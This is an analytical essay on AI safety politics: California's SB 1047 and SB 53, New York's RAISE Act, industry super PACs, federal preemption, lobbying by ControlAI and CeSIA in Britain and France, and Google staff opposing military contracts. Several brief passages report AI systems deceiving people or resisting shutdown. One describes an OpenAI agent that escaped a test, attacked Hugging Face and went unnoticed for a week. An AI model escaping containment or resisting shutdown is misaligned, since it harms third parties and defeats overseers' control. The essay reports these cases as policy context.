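The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor." The table compares the final versions. An operation here is a single arithmetic step in training. 10²⁶ operations is more computing power than all but the largest models had used by then.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
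|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million | Those training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, starting before training | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it |
| Shutdown | Company must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
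| Release | Not allowed if the model poses an unreasonable risk | Allowed if the company publishes a report on the model |
| Independent audit | Required | Not required |
| Updating the thresholds | State body could adopt new rules | State department can only advise the legislature |
| What triggers liability | Harm or imminent risk | Failure to publish, report or follow the plan |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, or 30% for repeat offenses | $1 million per violation |

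For a model whose training computing power cost $1 billion, SB 1047 would have capped penalties at $100 million for a first offense and $300 million for a repeat. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face its main duties.

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. California can fine a company for breaking its own published safety plan even if nobody has been hurt, whereas the August 2024 amendments had tied SB 1047's penalties to harm or imminent risk. But each company writes its own plan, and SB 53 sets no minimum for how safe the plan must be. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects some employees who report serious risks.

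Legislators weakened SB 53 in amendments on September 5. The version that the Assembly committee approved 10 to 0 in July would have required independent audits from 2030 and allowed penalties of up to $10 million. Legislators dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also let companies submit summaries of the risks from models used only internally in confidence to a state office, instead of publishing them. The committee's staff wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns."

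### Why the second bill became law

The outside campaign of 2024 arguably made SB 53 possible. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but endorsed its aim, credited it with drawing attention to the threats and set up a process that led to another bill. The veto disappointed two famous computer scientists, several unions, much of Hollywood and a group of AI company employees, and Newsom may well have wanted a bill he could sign the following year. Much of the coalition also stayed together. Unions, children's advocates and AI safety organizations supported SB 53, and two of SB 1047's three sponsors also sponsored SB 53.

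The campaign may also have helped SB 53 through a radical flank effect, by making it look moderate. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic contrasted the bill's disclosure requirements with "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts." SB 1047 made this comparison possible, and a company that wanted to seem reasonable could oppose that bill and support SB 53.

But the evidence that SB 53 passed because it was weaker and companies accepted it is more direct. The campaign for SB 1047 was large and well known, and the bill still failed. SB 53 required much less of companies, and legislators cut it further in the weeks before the final vote. Anthropic gave guarded approval to SB 1047 in 2024 and clearly supported SB 53 in 2025, explaining that the new bill would formalize practices that Anthropic and several rivals already followed. The main trade groups still wanted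 changes, but some of them thanked legislators for the amendments, and the Assembly committee's list of opponents did not name OpenAI, Google or Meta.

Anthropic's second stated reason for its support was that competition might otherwise push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. So at least one company had a reason to accept the bill besides its weakness.

Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 also suggest that the bill's content mattered, though one of them does not fit well with his signing of SB 53. He had objected that SB 1047 covered only large and expensive models, but SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue. His working group had cautioned against thresholds based on developer size, as several trade groups reminded legislators. If the objection about coverage had been decisive in 2024, he should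 have vetoed SB 53 as well. His complaint about SB 1047's strictness is consistent with both decisions, because SB 53 contains almost no strict standards.

The expert advice had a similarly uneven effect, and it did not survive where it would have placed a serious burden on companies. It gave Newsom the empirical basis he had asked for, and transparency and incident reporting became the core of the law. But legislators removed the audits, even though the Assembly committee had noted that these also fitted the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

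Federal policy offers another explanation, largely independent of either strategy in California. Newsom's 2024 veto message pointed to the work of the federal AI Safety Institute. By September 2025, President Trump had rescinded Biden's executive order on AI and Congress had passed no comparable law. Newsom said that in signing SB 53 he was "pressing the federal government to act on national standards" (quoted in MLex, *California AI safety law targeting large tech companies enacted by governor*, 2025). The lack of federal rules had made a state law more valuable, whether or not anyone campaigned for it.

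Newsom probably signed SB 53 because it was weaker than SB 1047 and faced less opposition, while the campaign for the earlier bill may help explain why there was a second bill at all. If so, the outside and inside strategies reinforced each other, because public pressure created demand for legislation and inside negotiators supplied a version the governor would accept. But nobody can know whether Newsom would have signed a bill like SB 53 if SB 1047 had never existed.

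California's bills only partly fit Wolton's division of labor, in which inside lobbying changes a bill's content and outside lobbying changes its fate. The division fits fairly well for Anthropic, which negotiated over the text of SB 1047, and for the actors and unions, who tried to get it signed. It fits less well for the startup founders and open-source developers, whose public complaints helped change the text, and for SB 53, whose content largely settled its fate. SB 53 is closer to another part of Wolton's model, in which a politician offers a compromise small enough to avoid an expensive fight, but the model doesn't include a governor who must accept the compromise and can veto the bill.

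### New York's RAISE Act

New York provides a partial check. In June 2025 its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, written by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. Like SB 53, it required a safety plan and reports of serious incidents, but it would have given companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of SB 53's 15 days. The Assembly committee in California noted that the act's penalties ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

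Groups such as Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, publicly urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the act. She signed it in December 2025, after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amended act kept the 72-hour deadline.

Again, then, a strong bill passed the legislature and was weakened before the governor signed it, this time without a veto in between. This somewhat supports the view that governors, who worry about driving companies away, will accept disclosure rules but not large penalties. But the two cases are not independent, because Hochul could copy a law that Newsom had already signed. Illinois later passed a law of its own. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores,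 Gounardes and colleagues, September 2026) called the three states' laws the strongest in the country but asked the companies to agree on a slower pace themselves, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

### Opponents turn to elections

Opponents of state AI laws have an outside strategy too. Leading the Future, the network of political committees, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The network raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS. It includes a nonprofit, Build American AI, that does not have to name its donors and presents its campaigns against stricter rules as grassroots opinion, according to Citation Needed's tracker.

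The main network on the other side is Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). By November 2026, committees linked to the AI industry had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

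The two networks' largest fight was over Bores, who ran in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. His loss is a weak warning to legislators who might write another RAISE Act, because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, and Leicht, in *The Flood*, describes Lasher as the presumptive nominee from the start.

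The general election went badly for the industry's candidates. Leading the Future's largest spending in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline." Stan reported that Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the AI and cryptocurrency committees won races their candidates were always going to win, while most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost.

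These results don't show that voters punished candidates for taking the money. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress and most Republicans backed by either network lost, but some of those Republicans would surely have lost anyway.

Seats won are also a poor measure of what the spending achieved because, as in Wolton's model, the threat of an attack may be enough to influence legislators. Leicht argues that congressional leaders have discouraged members from taking any position on AI because they fear turning races into fights about it. He does not count the legislators who kept quiet, which would be hard to do. If he is right, the safety groups' spending also contributes to the silence, because a candidate may fear the fight itself more than either side.

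### Attempts to override state laws

Federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject, would let the industry undo laws such as SB 53 without defeating them one state at a time. The most direct attempt at preemption failed in July 2025, when the US Senate removed a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, about three months before Newsom signed SB 53.

The Trump administration then tried to act without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the main steps. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In July the Federal Trade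 Commission proposed a statement that federal rules could implicitly override state laws like Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws.

The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but the state replaced the law before any court ruled. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, which is based mainly on giving people notice, in May 2026. EPIC complained that it removed many of the original act's safety and testing requirements. Colorado's legislators almost certainly considered the lawsuits, though they may have had other reasons to rewrite the law.

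Congress came closer to a bargain in June 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft that would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, as Leicht describes it, the federal government would have adopted its own version of the strongest state rules on frontier AI, made them easier to enforce, and increased support for the federal institute that tests models.

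Prominent safety groups rejected the deal. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has ties to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan that linked preemption to school shootings, without mentioning the draft's safety rules. Leicht, who liked the draft, thinks the groups refused because they expected growing public concern to bring a better offer later, and because they wanted to keep a broad alliance with unions and child safety groups that would never have traded away state laws for narrow rules on frontier AI. He worries that other legislators will now be afraid to propose anything new. If he is right, outside pressure is damaging the inside strategy by making it politically risky to negotiate.

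Later events have partly favored the groups' first bet. Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about risks, independent audits and incident reporting. But on November 19 Trahan called for "floor preemption," under which any state law that protects people more than the federal one would remain in force. The advertisements may have influenced her, and so may the election, which gave her party control of the House from January 2027 and much less need to compromise.

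As of late November 2026, Congress has passed no law that overrides state AI laws in general. The wording of any future one could determine whether California can restore the independent audits that legislators cut from SB 53. The FRONTIER Act's original language would probably prevent the state from doing so, but Trahan's version could allow it if whoever interprets the law agrees that an audit requirement is "more protective."

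## Briefing lawmakers and ministers in Britain and France

In California, reformers had a state senator willing to write their bills. Elsewhere, people outside the companies may first have to explain to politicians what frontier AI is and why it might need new rules. Two nonprofits do this in very different ways. ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, briefs large numbers of British parliamentarians and asks them for public support. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, mostly sends private advice to a few officials.

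### ControlAI in the British Parliament

ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* counts 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, up from about 70 by May 2025. García Martínez, who wrote it, led the effort and gave 126 of the briefings to parliamentarians and 14 to their staff. About 42% were for MPs in the House of Commons, 35% for peers in the House of Lords, and the rest for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Including those in other countries, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026 (Andrea, 2026, *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*).

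ControlAI combined an inside strategy, private briefings, with a request that British parliamentarians sign a public statement. The statement cites experts' warnings of extinction, calls superintelligence a threat to national and global security, and urges the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. More than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026, although MPs and staffers who saw the statement early on had warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction."

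ControlAI had 125 supporters by May 5, 2026, after more than 160 meetings, with 93 in Westminster and 32 in the other legislatures, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. The analysis estimates that ControlAI won over about 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the cause. At that rate, 160 meetings would have produced about 78 signatures, so many of the 125 probably agreed with ControlAI before they met.

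The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to find. Their number then grew steadily to 40 or 50, and faster after that. García Martínez attributes the faster growth mainly to supporters introducing ControlAI to their colleagues and to more constituents using its online tool to email their MPs, which made the issue more salient. The emails would complement the briefings if they made each one more likely to succeed. But introductions alone could explain the faster growth, and García Martínez also credits the spread of deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development.

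Peers have no constituents, so the House of Lords provides a rough check on whether emails from constituents make lawmakers more likely to sign. The 93 Westminster supporters were split almost equally between the two houses, although ControlAI had briefed about 59 MPs and 49 peers by February. Peers were therefore at least as willing as MPs to sign, without emails from constituents. But peers also never face reelection, which may make it easier for them to sign an alarming statement. A better test would compare MPs who received many emails before their briefings with similar MPs who received few.

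### From signatures to a government response

The campaign clearly helped put superintelligence on Parliament's agenda. When Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a debate on an international moratorium in January 2026, he thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The month before, an MP opening a debate on AI safety had also thanked two members of the protest group PauseAI for helping to prepare it (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

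ControlAI also began to write legislation. It worked with Labour MP Alex Sobel on a proposal to let a minister shut down data centers in an AI emergency, and more than ten MPs supported it, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. In September 2026 Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. It would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain, create criminal offenses to enforce the ban, and require the government to seek a global ban. Bills from individual members very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes.

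Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused, but it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

On November 30, Burnham went further and called for an international agreement on four principles: people should keep control of AI, developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts should check developers' safety measures, and AI should serve the public good. He asked the companies to be transparent but did not require it. He also created a Cabinet committee on AI and promised to put AI at the top of Britain's G20 agenda in 2027, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's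 Office, 2026).

Burnham explained the change to a committee of MPs in a session transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He credited the government's AI Security Institute, conversations with the leading companies, and other world leaders. The institute had just warned him by letter that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. He also told the MPs that organizations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

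This testimony suggests that inside advice and alarming events are a better explanation than ControlAI's campaign. It isn't conclusive, since a prime minister may prefer to credit experts, and ControlAI had also briefed staff in the prime minister's office under the previous government. But the four principles resemble Sobel's ban much less than they resemble a report that a Commons committee had published two weeks earlier. Byrne, who chairs that committee, pointed out the resemblance to its report. The proposed ban may have made the committee's ideas look moderate, though the evidence for this is little more than the timing.

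### CeSIA's private advice

A co-founder of CeSIA estimated in 2026 that 70% of the center's work is invisible to the public because it consists of private memos and letters, each written for a single policymaker. CeSIA works with ministers' advisers in Paris and with international bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Its public work includes a global call for "red lines" that AI must not cross.

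The co-founder distinguishes three ways of approaching an official:

- **The bazooka.** The adviser arrives with a prepared message and delivers it, without spending much time on what the official needs. The co-founder began this way.
- **The useful assistant.** The adviser finds out what the official is working on that month and helps with it, perhaps by sending a short note or introducing someone. The subject may have little to do with the adviser's main concern.
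- **The trusted advisor.** Weeks or months later, the official calls with a question closer to that concern. By then the two trust each other, and the adviser can explain the risks more frankly.

CeSIA used its access this way in its work on the Hiroshima AI Process, a reporting framework that began at the G7 and has a list of questions for companies to answer in public. The center got questions added about whistleblower protection and about the point at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable. The answers could give outsiders information they would otherwise lack, though the questions don't require a company to stop doing anything.

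### Why a failed meeting costs more in a ministry

The co-founder thinks the bazooka can work in a parliament, which has hundreds of members. In the executive branch, perhaps only three or four people matter for a given decision, and they all know each other.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a blunt briefing wins over half of the people who hear it and alienates a fifth. Briefing 100 members of a parliament would then produce about 50 supporters and 20 people who avoid the group in future. But suppose the group briefs four officials who talk to each other, and all four will refuse further meetings if any one of them is alienated. If their reactions to the briefing are independent, the chance that the group loses access to all four is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%.

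The two countries' constitutions also affect whom it makes sense to brief. In Britain, prime ministers come from Parliament, and an MP can vote on a bill, question a minister or later become one. In France, the president appoints the prime minister, and much of the law on frontier AI comes from the European Union. The co-founder would therefore rather speak to the two or three relevant people in the French executive than try to persuade the whole parliament. If CeSIA had three times the staff, though, it would assign a third of them to work like ControlAI's, because French MPs can ask questions in committee, sign open letters and give ministers political cover.

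Access to the executive can also end suddenly. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by February 2026, but by July Britain had a new prime minister, Burnham, who had appointed an AI minister to attend Cabinet. ControlAI still had its supporters in Parliament, and Ahmed (2026) reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that more than 125 lawmakers now backed the campaign. A lawmaker's signature is not binding, however, whereas a well-placed official can sometimes change policy without a vote.

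The co-founder also worries that outsiders who demand a moratorium neglect more modest requests that governments might grant, such as transparency rules and mandatory incident reporting. Events in Britain partly support this concern, because Burnham's principles include openness and incident reporting, while his government rejected a ban. But in its original statement, ControlAI asked only for binding regulation, so supporters could join without endorsing a ban.

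### What officials need to know, and who can tell them

Some of what politicians don't know about AI is easy to explain. British parliamentarians often have only two to five staff, and García Martínez found them very surprised to learn that when AI systems deceive people or resist shutdown, no engineer programmed them to do so. Anyone who has read the published research can explain this. García Martínez, for example, trained as an economist.

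Decisions about particular models are harder, because the necessary facts are often inside a company.

| What an official may need to know | Who can find out | Does it take the company's consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Why experts fear losing control of AI | Anyone who reads the research | No |
| What a released model can do | Government institutes, evaluators, academics, some campaigners | Not for basic tests, but often for deeper access |
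| Whether an unreleased model is dangerous | The company and testers it invites | Yes |
| How far a company uses AI to build its next model | The company and those it tells | Yes |
| Whether a model has escaped its test environment | The company, and sometimes the victims | Usually |

Britain's AI Security Institute is the main attempt to put this expertise inside a government. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. But it has no legal power to make companies share their models, and in 2024 a committee of MPs reported that some developers had not given it the access it needed for such tests (Rowe, *MPs on AI*).

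Two years later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concluded that voluntary cooperation still does not guarantee that companies will provide access to new models before release, disclose incidents, or act when the institute considers a model less safe than they do. Independent evaluators have similar trouble. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

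Outsiders occasionally learn something important without a company's permission. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and attacked the AI startup Hugging Face, which, as the victim, was able to detect and disclose the attack. Ahmed recounts that the agent had reportedly been outside its test area for a week before OpenAI noticed. If the agent had stayed within OpenAI's own network, the public might have had to rely on OpenAI, or on a reporting law such as SB 53, to find out.

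### Whether scarce expertise helps or hurts

Inside advice is more valuable to a government when expertise is scarce. The AI Security Institute could tell Burnham with some authority that companies were already using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute also told him current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. ControlAI could make similar claims, but a minister would have less reason to trust them.

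Inside experience can also strengthen an outside campaign. Sobel cited Geoffrey Irving, until recently the institute's chief scientific officer, when he argued for his bill in the PoliticsHome article *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*. Irving thinks the best plan is not to build superintelligence yet. An MP with no technical background can cite Irving's view to answer the charge that only alarmists want a ban.

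But the same scarcity makes it hard for outsiders to judge what insiders accept. If the institute agrees that a company's safeguards are good enough, campaigners who cannot test the model do not know whether the safeguards work or whether the institute wanted to avoid a quarrel with a company whose goodwill it needs. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow louder. The institute's letter to Burnham was hardly timid, but it warned about the industry in general, which is less likely to endanger the institute's access than criticism of one company's model.

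The CeSIA co-founder says a technical disagreement makes such judgments even harder. Insiders tend to welcome each new safeguard as another layer of protection. If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous failures, and they miss them independently, only 0.1% get past all three. Many outsiders expect that a sufficiently capable AI system would defeat all the safeguards in the same way, so close to 10% would still get through. The co-founder thinks that audits, liability and limits on release probably fail for different reasons, but is less sure about technical safeguards. An outsider who can't settle this question can't tell whether a safeguard won by an insider really reduces risk.

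ControlAI avoids part of the problem because it opposes superintelligence altogether, and its position doesn't require knowing how any current model performed in a test. Enforcing a ban would still take expertise, since someone would have to decide whether an unfinished model was close to the prohibited kind. ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* provides for monitoring as well as prohibition.

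Public pressure could help most by making more of the information available. The Commons committee lists several missing safeguards, including legal powers to access models, independent verification of safety claims and mandatory incident reporting. So far the government has relied on requests. If campaigners persuaded Parliament to fill these gaps, the institute's private advice would rest on better evidence, and outsiders could check more of what companies and officials told them.

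### Objections to invisible work

A reader who works on AI policy in France objected that CeSIA's influence is very hard to measure and that the successes the co-founder partly credited to it would probably have happened anyway. The co-founder replied that the account listed major policy outcomes only to show that invisible work matters, and added a statement that CeSIA was not in the vast majority of the rooms involved. CeSIA claims credit only for results that people can check now or soon, such as its changes to the Hiroshima questions and to part of a UNESCO draft on red lines.

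A colleague raised a different attribution problem, suggesting that insiders may have been able to push only because of outside pressure. The co-founder partly agreed, saying that English-language press coverage of AI risk had made many doors easier to open, "but someone still had to walk through them." If neither the coverage nor the advisers could have changed policy alone, the two were complements. The account includes no case in which an official rejected CeSIA's advice before the coverage and accepted it afterward, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

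CeSIA commissioned a survey that found French supporters of AI red lines outnumbered opponents by nine to one, across parties. The center can now tell a minister's adviser that backing a measure carries little political risk. That may matter more to a nervous official than another technical memo, though the co-founder doesn't name a decision that the poll changed.

The French critic's more serious objection was that nobody can correct work they don't see. A bad private memo may mislead one of the few officials who matter, or discredit every other group that wants to advise them, without anyone outside finding out. Its author would then escape the criticism and damage to reputation that follow a bad public proposal. The co-founder had already replied that CeSIA takes advice from politically experienced people and tries to be useful rather than confrontational. This should prevent some tactless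 meetings, but it doesn't ensure that the advice is right.

The critic also argued that trusted advisers have an incentive to avoid giving unwelcome news and so end up slowing change. The co-founder had acknowledged this danger, writing that an adviser who never explains the real risks may become a sycophant. CeSIA measures its success partly by how often official documents cite its recommendations, and Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI makes a related criticism of this measure. He argues that officials mostly cite what they already find acceptable, so a rising count may mean that the center has adapted to the government.

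The critic wanted more openness about the reasoning behind inside work, not less of the work itself. Burnham gave an example of this when he published the AI Security Institute's letter the day after it arrived. Campaigners, companies and other scientists could then dispute its claims, and the institute could not easily tell ministers one thing in private and the public another. Few private memos are published this way, and an adviser who expected publication might write more cautiously.

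## Google employees and military contracts, 2018 and 2026

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US military use its AI models for classified work, over the objections of hundreds of employees. In 2018 employees had objected to a much smaller military contract, and Google decided not to renew it. Executives made both decisions without a vote by legislators, and the strongest pressure on them came from their own employees. Both cases involve the same company, but the government's demands, the job market and Google's policy on military work all changed between them.

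### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google joined it as a subcontractor in September 2017, and around February 2018 employees started a petition asking the company to stay out of "the business of war." *Google worker rebellion against military project grows* (2018) reported that about 4,000 people had signed it by mid-May and about a dozen were resigning. Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018) reported that the petition had more than 4,000 signatures by June 1, when Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract after it expired in March 2019.

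Google gave up more than the contract's $9 million. Its cloud executives had expected the work to bring in over $250 million, and they hoped it would help Google win larger defense contracts, one worth up to $10 billion. But Google was unlikely to win those contracts anyway, because it had less experience than its rivals with the older systems that big agencies prefer.

The employees had help from people outside Google and from a senior leader within it. They addressed the petition to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, but journalists soon reported on it, and a group of academics wrote a letter supporting it. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, was willing to sell services such as Gmail to the military but had reservations about autonomous weapons. Nobody knows whether the petition would have worked if it had stayed private.

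Google then published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google removed that promise from its public website in February 2025.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Early in 2026 the Pentagon began pressing AI companies to accept contracts that allowed any lawful use of their models. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, but the government rejected any restrictions, according to Metz in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Legal experts told Nolan that the government can already legally buy commercial data about Americans and have AI systems analyze it, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance.

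The Pentagon gave Anthropic until Friday, February 27 to comply, and Anthropic refused. That day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026, *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"*). The label lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier on national security grounds. Hegseth first claimed that military contractors could not use Anthropic's models even in their other work, but he later backed down (Turner, 2026, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*). OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline.

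Anthropic sued in two courts to challenge the designations because the Pentagon had invoked two different laws, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy organized an amicus brief (a document in which outsiders advise a court) in Anthropic's defense. Researchers at rival companies Google and OpenAI signed it, including Dean, by then Google's chief scientist. Microsoft filed its own brief, but Google did not.

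The two courts reached opposite conclusions. A federal judge in California provisionally blocked one designation in March. In August the court ruled that the designation violated Anthropic's right to free speech because the government had based it on the company's public comments about safe uses of its AI, according to Mealey's *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, and the designation upheld in Washington still shuts Anthropic out of military contracts.

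A 2–1 majority of the appeals court found ample support for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Anthropic's Claude models was a national security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

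### Turner's campaign inside Google

Alex Turner was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models. In January 2026, after Department of Homeland Security officers killed two people, he began campaigning for Google to stop selling cloud services to the agencies involved. As the Pentagon increased its pressure on AI companies, he turned to trying to keep Google from accepting a contract without limits.

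Turner decided not to rely on a mass petition. Google had already ignored a large petition about immigration enforcement, and he thought the company would care much less about losing 100 ordinary engineers than about losing a few famous ones. He focused on Dean, who in 2018 had signed a pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and hoped Dean would tell Pichai he could not stay if Google signed the contract.

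Turner avoided building a larger group of potential resigners because he expected Google to break it up by offering some of them large bonuses to stay. If each of five people had an 80% chance of resisting such an offer, and they decided independently, the chance that all five would resist would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

In early February Dean suggested that Turner email Pichai, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, and Google Cloud head Thomas Kurian. None of them replied, but Dean agreed to have lunch with Turner in March.

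Turner also looked for allies outside the company. Two days before Anthropic's deadline, he attended a Paris conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. He asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio for a public statement, but Bengio's office declined without explanation. Stuart Russell, who leads the association's steering committee and had campaigned against autonomous weapons for years, called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket" on stage. According to Turner, Russell also agreed to seek a joint statement and poll the association's members.

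The association never held the poll or made a statement. Its interim director gave Turner several reasons, including that Anthropic had already taken its stand, and later stopped answering when Turner asked for introductions to senior people at Google. Turner tells only his side of these exchanges, but they are an example of outsiders with relevant prestige doing little to help an insider who asked for it.

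Inside Google DeepMind, Turner posted a message in a discussion channel urging the company to stand with Anthropic. More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart, and he privately invited them to sign a petition to Dean. Turner counted about 250 signatures, while Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reports over 100. He asked signers not to share the petition and refused to speak to journalists, even off the record, because he wanted to change the company from within.

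The amicus brief was his main attempt to apply outside pressure. He encouraged Dean to sign it and recruited 8 of the 18 signers from Google DeepMind. According to a New York Times report that Turner quotes, some Pentagon officials were already hesitant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven, and the brief increased their concern that it might back out again. If so, the signers affected the negotiations by making Google look like an unreliable supplier, whether or not they changed any executive's mind. In 2018 a defense official had similarly described the disagreement inside Google as "baggage." But Google and the Pentagon still reached a deal within six weeks of the Times report.

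Turner wanted Dean to have something specific to ask for, so he used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal. Its main provisions were:

- Contracts would prohibit autonomous targeting without human control and untargeted profiling, but would allow uses such as missile defense.
- Google's chief scientist would appoint a review body to advise on contracts, with two of its seven seats for the cloud division.
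- The review body could delay a contract by at most ten days.
- Executives could overrule the body, but a yearly report to all AI employees would reveal that they had done so.

Turner also included less important provisions that he was prepared to give up in negotiations. An expert on the law of military AI called the proposal "actually pretty good" and suggested improvements.

At their lunch on March 17, Turner proposed that Dean lead the review body. Dean did not take up the idea, and Turner has not described the rest of the conversation. On April 1, Turner wrote to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They did not respond at first, but one then referred him to junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said he would not hear back for months. The Pentagon had told AI contractors to accept its terms by July 8.

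Senior managers kept telling Turner that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not sign the contract. He circulated a memo arguing that the leaders would sign, citing the company's large government business and its exposure to antitrust cases, but he did not persuade the managers. Their reassurance may have been the most damaging reply he received, because employees who trust their managers to refuse a contract have little reason to organize against it.

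Turner gives a detailed account and admits that he failed, but he cannot know what Dean or Hassabis told Pichai in private. He guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, because the final contract contained no binding limits. The contract would have been the same if Dean had made the threat and Pichai had rejected it, although the fact that Dean stayed for three more months makes that less likely.

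### The agreement and Google's explanation

On Monday, April 27, Google employees made public a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified military work. More than 600 had signed it, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported that Google signed the agreement at 4 p.m. the same day. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter later gathered about 1,000 signatures.

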